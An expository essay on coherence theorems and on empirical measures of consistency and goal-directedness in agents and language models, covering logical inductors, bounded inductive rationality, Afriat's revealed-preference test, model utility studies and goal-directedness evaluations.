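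When k is small, a trader can miss inconsistent prices. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are each in Paris or Rome, and for each pair, an agent will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the two are in different cities. Any two of these claims can both be true, so a trader limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit. But the three can't all be true, because at least two of the people must be in the same city. A trader that can use three claims sells the agent all three tickets for a total of $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

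Dragonevskiy tested language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, treating the probability a model gave to answering "yes" as its price for a claim. Within one question format, the prices were close to coherent. Traders who could combine a claim with its negation, or the same claim in two formats, could make a sure profit of up to 15 cents per ticket.

Training a model to predict text may cause part of the problem. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in slightly different styles. A perfect predictor might give the claim a probability of 60% in the first style and 40% in the second. A trader could then buy a $1 bet on the claim for 40 cents in the second style and sell it for 60 cents in the first, gaining 20 cents for sure. The model is right to treat style as evidence about who is writing, but a user's rewording of a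 question is no evidence about the answer. More data can't remove this gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

Coherence has some value even if nobody bets. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Moving to that pair reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32 if the claim is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones reduces this error whatever the truth turns out to be.

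In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy trained models to leave the trader no profit, which cut the sure profit from negations by a factor of about 100. Half of the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a training term that rewarded calibration. The largest model became almost perfectly coherent partly by being almost certain about most questions, but a model that prices every claim at $0 or $1 can be coherent and still get most of the facts wrong.

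### From beliefs to decisions

An obvious next step is to have an agent maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. The agent would need beliefs about what would happen if it took each option, including those it never takes. If it wrongly believes that an option is terrible, it will avoid that option and never find out that it was wrong.

An option's value can also depend on what the agent chooses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a safe option that pays 1/2 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every mathematical fact would know its own choice, and so would know that the option it rejects is better. No agent can therefore know every mathematical fact and also choose the option it knows to be better.

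Their theory starts from experience instead. In each round, the agent faces a set of options, estimates the reward it will get, then chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent doesn't choose. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

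Given a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit, the agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards ends up no higher than zero.
2. It has a reason for every rejection that keeps happening. For each hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the agent tests it by following its recommendations in some rounds, and in those tests the total shortfall of the rewards from the promises grows without limit.

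The first condition stops the agent from meeting every promise with an inflated estimate, and the second stops it from ignoring good advice.

Suppose the agent can take either a known amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, or a bet that pays the value of some distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays about 0.5 on average in tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.49 when the known amount is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the 0.49 bound to 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn at least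 0.55 on average, which requires taking the bet when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.6, with ever rarer exceptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the winner's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but has an unlimited total, so a hypothesis with little money can always build up enough to be tested again.

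The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it had only as much time as they do, one of them would predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent could never test this hypothesis, so it would have no reason to reject it.

Another theorem is that if the agent can efficiently identify, in every round, an option that is sure to pay at least some amount, its average reward eventually reaches the average of those amounts. In the example with the safe option, the agent takes the 1/2 almost every time. Its regret is high because the option it turned down would have paid 1, but it could never have collected that 1, since that option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

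In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate when they play each other repeatedly, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. More generally, their play can settle close to any pattern that gives each player more than the best reward it could guarantee itself with a fixed move.

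### What a bounded criterion says about utility

Rewards serve as utility in this theory, which takes them as given. If an observer could choose the rewards freely, every agent would pass, as in Shah's construction. If the reward and the agent's estimate were both 1 in every round, the agent would never overestimate, and no hypothesis could promise more. So we again have to limit what the rewards can depend on.

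Suppose the values depend only on the food the agent ends up with, and consider an agent that always swaps its food round the circle and starts with each food equally often. Let the pizza be worth 1, the cookie 2/3 and the carrot 1/3. The agent earns 2/3 on average. Now take a hypothesis that always recommends the better of the two available foods and promises its exact value. Its promises are always accurate, and they average 8/9. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must average at least 8/9, which is more than it earns. The same argument works for any values that are not all equal.

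The criterion therefore gives the toy theorem's conclusion for this agent without assuming that it is exactly optimal or has unlimited computing time. But the conclusion holds only in the limit. An agent that chose sensibly in most rounds but went round the circle in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still satisfy the criterion.

One could also apply the idea behind logical induction to preferences, by requiring that no efficient trader can take unlimited money from the agent while risking only a limited amount. The published theorems show what a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" is worth, but no comparable result shows what a pizza is worth to the agent, so a trader's profit would be clear only when its trades left the agent with the same goods and less money. This criterion could rule out circular preferences that a trader can find and exploit repeatedly. It would not rule out preferential gaps,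 because an agent with gaps can refuse the trade that completes the circle.

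## Testing consistency on records of real choices

Most of the theorems so far assume that an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a coherence theorem that needs only a finite record of purchases and prices. Economists use it to test whether people choose consistently, and researchers have recently tried it on language models.

### Afriat's theorem

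Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two trips. On the first, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans. On the second, rice costs $2 and beans cost $1, and she buys 5 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. Each basket would have cost only $9 on the other trip.

If more food is always better, no utility function fits these purchases. On the first trip she could have bought the second basket and spent another $3 on food, so the first basket must be worth more to her than the second. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows that the second basket is worth more than the first.

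A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every other basket the shopper could afford, and a strict preference over those that cost less than she spent. Afriat proved that a record fits some utility function that increases with the amount of every good exactly when no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. This condition is called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Requiring utility to increase rules out the constant utility function, which fits every record.

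When there is no such cycle, we can construct a utility function. Suppose the shopper had bought 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans on the first trip, and 2 of rice and 8 of beans on the second. Each basket would have cost $18 on the other trip. Define a basket's utility as the lower of its costs at the two trips' prices. Both of her baskets then have a utility of 12, and nothing she could have bought with $12 on either trip has a higher utility. Afriat's general construction also takes the lowest of several costs, after rescaling each one and adding a constant. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if the data pass this test, no other test of the same data could show that the shopper wasn't maximising some utility function.

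A shopper can pass the test and still plan her spending badly. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that the axiom does not restrict how she spreads her spending over time. If she buys 10 kilos of rice at $3 a kilo and 1 kilo a week later at $1 a kilo, she passes, although swapping the two amounts would have saved her $18.

### How far from consistent

Long records often contain at least one cycle, so economists usually report how serious the cycles are. Afriat's *efficiency index* counts a revealed preference only if the rejected basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, below which no cycles remain. In the first example, each rejected basket would have cost 9/12 of her budget, so the index is 0.75. The index allows for error much as the approximate toy theorem does, but it measures the error in money.

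Removing one link breaks a cycle, so the index depends on the link that can be removed with the smallest budget reduction. If the shopper's second basket had been 4.2 kilos of rice and 3.6 of beans, it would have cost $11.40 on the first trip. The index would then be 0.95, even though the first basket would still have cost only $9 on the second trip. If she had instead bought 4 kilos of each on the second trip, that basket would have cost exactly $12 on the first. Her purchases would still fail Afriat's test, but the index would be 1. Andrews proves that such an exact match has probability zero if an experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper spends her whole budget.

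A finite record of choices can also be tested for consistency with expected utility. Suppose a red ticket pays $10 if a hidden card is red, and a blue ticket pays $10 if it is blue. An investor with $12 buys 4 red tickets at $2 each and 4 blue ones at $1 each. The red price then falls to $1, and she spends another $12 on 3 red tickets and 9 blue ones. She passes Afriat's test, because the second set of tickets would have cost $15 at the first prices. But she can't be a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility with fixed beliefs. For such a maximiser, buying more blue tickets at the same price implies that an extra dollar is worth no more to her than before, but buying fewer red tickets at half the price implies that it is worth at least twice as much. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition for a record to be consistent with such a maximiser. Their condition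 plays the same role for a finite record as Savage's axioms do for a ranking of every conceivable act, although it covers only risk-averse agents and payoffs in money.

### People and language models as shoppers

In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a study of 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 choices, dividing a budget between two accounts at prices that changed from round to round. Only one account would pay out, and the two were equally likely. The average efficiency index was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before the cycles disappeared. People whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. This association remained after the economists controlled for several other differences between households, which suggests that the index measures a skill people also use outside the experiment.

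Language models soon did better than people on tests like this. In 2023, according to Andrews, GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 on choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. But these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and a high score is easy to get. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score exactly 1. A 2025 study found that models failed the generalized axiom much more often when the prompt gave them a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

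### Preferences that models state

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models for their preferences directly. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model compare them in pairs and answer only "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

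Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, for example, this is 76%. A model fails the test if no such numbers predict its answers well. Larger models fitted better. Their answers also contained fewer cycles among three outcomes, with a frequency below 1% in the largest models. Answering at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

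Mazeika and colleagues presented the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This prevents order from favouring an outcome, but it hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between everything. They treated firm answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap.

One of their tests is close to the toy theorem, since it attaches rewards only to final states. It uses 20 small worlds, each with two starting states and two final ones. If one start leads to the better ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the utilities of the two starts should differ by half as much as those of the two endings. The stated preferences of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it wasn't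 just a result of having adjustable parameters. This is some evidence that the models value situations for what they lead to, but they only compared descriptions and didn't have to act. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effects of order and context separately. They gave twelve models choices between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, and required a single-token answer. A model computes a score for each possible token before it picks one. At the usual setting, each extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly where they could, and estimated them from repeated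 answers where a company hides them.

The models almost always rejected an investment that was both riskier and less profitable than another, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change its score. Suppose reordering the list takes one point off A's lead over B. If A led by 2 points, the odds of the model choosing A fall from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so it will still usually choose A. If A led by half a point, the preference reverses. A model can therefore rank very different options consistently and still choose unreliably between similar ones.

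Language models may choose more consistently when they reason before answering. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but far better compliance in models that used extra reasoning. He also cites 2025 work in which researchers built money pumps and Dutch books that worked against language models, which is direct evidence that the models' choices can be exploited. However, a model that passed all these tests might still not pursue any goal over a long series of actions.

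### Scoring a policy by the goals it fits

Two measures from 2024 apply to whole policies and so come closer to the toy theorem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts what an agent does. The paper models the agent as choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for an agent that acts at random and larger for a more competent one. An observer chooses the β that best predicts the agent's actions. The agent's score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the average logarithm of the probabilities predicted for those actions, minus the average that random guessing would achieve.

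In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

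If the observer doesn't know the goal, he can also search for the utilities that best predict the agent's choices. MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goals over variables that exclude the agent's own actions, to avoid the trivial fit in Shah's construction.

We can compare the measure with the toy theorem by scoring the agent that swaps cookie for carrot, carrot for pizza, and pizza for cookie. If it always swaps and starts with each food equally often, it scores 0 for goals about the food it ends up with. The changes in value from the three swaps add up to zero, so making one swap more predictable makes another less so, and no set of values predicts the agent's choices better than guessing. An agent whose choices match a strict ranking scores 0.69. The measure also gives intermediate scores. If the swapping agent starts with a carrot half the time and each other food a quarter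 of the time, it scores about 0.05, because valuing pizza above carrot helps predict its most common choice.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. A low score for tomorrow therefore rules out a high one for next week, but a high score for tomorrow is no evidence that the agent has goals beyond tomorrow.

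Under this measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula allows β to be negative. Even a perfect agent scores low if its goal is easy. When the researchers enlarged the target in a small grid from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for that goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying. A low score may also mean only that the observer left out the variable the agent cares about.

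The other measure, from *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, compares two ways to generate a policy. The first is to choose a policy at random. The second is to choose a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's score is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does.

With the three foods and one move left, each of the eight policies has a probability of 1/8 under the first method. If the random rewards are attached to the foods, the six policies that match a ranking each have a probability of 1/6 under the second method, so they score (1/6)/(1/8) = 4/3. The other two policies, always swapping and always keeping, score 0. If the random rewards are attached to the moves instead, all eight policies are equally likely under both methods and score 1.

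In larger worlds these probabilities are too hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). In random worlds with ten states, the best predictor was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies did so less often.

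Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, applied the method to a taxi game with 500 states and checked it against Wentworth's idea of coherence. They took trained policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's ratings should have dropped but stayed about the same. Further changes that didn't affect how often the taxi stood still also didn't change the ratings. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifier was measuring something like standing still, not coherence.

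They also questioned Wentworth's definition because a taxi program's value table fitted a Bellman equation with no intermediate rewards worse as training went on. This is a poor reason to reject the definition, because the taxi game takes off a point for an ordinary move and gives 20 for a delivery, so a correct table should violate that equation. A table of zeros, the usual starting point for this kind of training, satisfies it perfectly.

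### What an agent's mistakes show

When an agent fails at a task, it may have the wrong goal or just be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias (how far the average result is from the right one) and variance (how much the results differ). They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

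The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones.

Part of such a pattern can come from how error-incoherence is calculated. In the programming tasks, the researchers scored each test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes a test with probability p, the average error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to average error, is p. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% becomes four times as "incoherent" on that test. One comparison largely avoids this problem.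 The researchers divided the attempts at each task into those with more actions than usual and those with fewer. The two groups had similar scores, but the longer attempts were more incoherent. This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, because asking for more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most models.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. This test does concern a long-range goal, because it measures how far the model ends up from the lowest point.

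"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited because the paper used tasks on which training was believed to have rewarded roughly the right thing. The paper acknowledges that bias could dominate if training had rewarded the wrong thing. Scattered results also don't show that an agent has no goal, since an archer with an unsteady hand may always aim at the same target.

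Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) also took ability into account in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by comparing each model's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an imprecise ruler. The researchers tested separately how accurately the model could estimate heights. Suppose a random tower averages 15 cm, the model's accuracy would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Any score below 1 counts as a failure to use its abilities fully. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only a little.

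Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model for the causes of its mistakes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square in 300 grids, ten times in each, with the whole grid visible. On grids 7 squares wide, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. A drop would have suggested that the model relied on familiar layouts instead of looking for the goal.

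A useless key affected the model's behaviour. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. By the toy theorem's standard, a detour is not a mistake if the agent arrives in time, so nearly all these runs are consistent with an agent that cares only about the goal square. In a harder grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key.

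The researchers then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, but some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the same square. It is also unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the activity of single layers at the points where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change.
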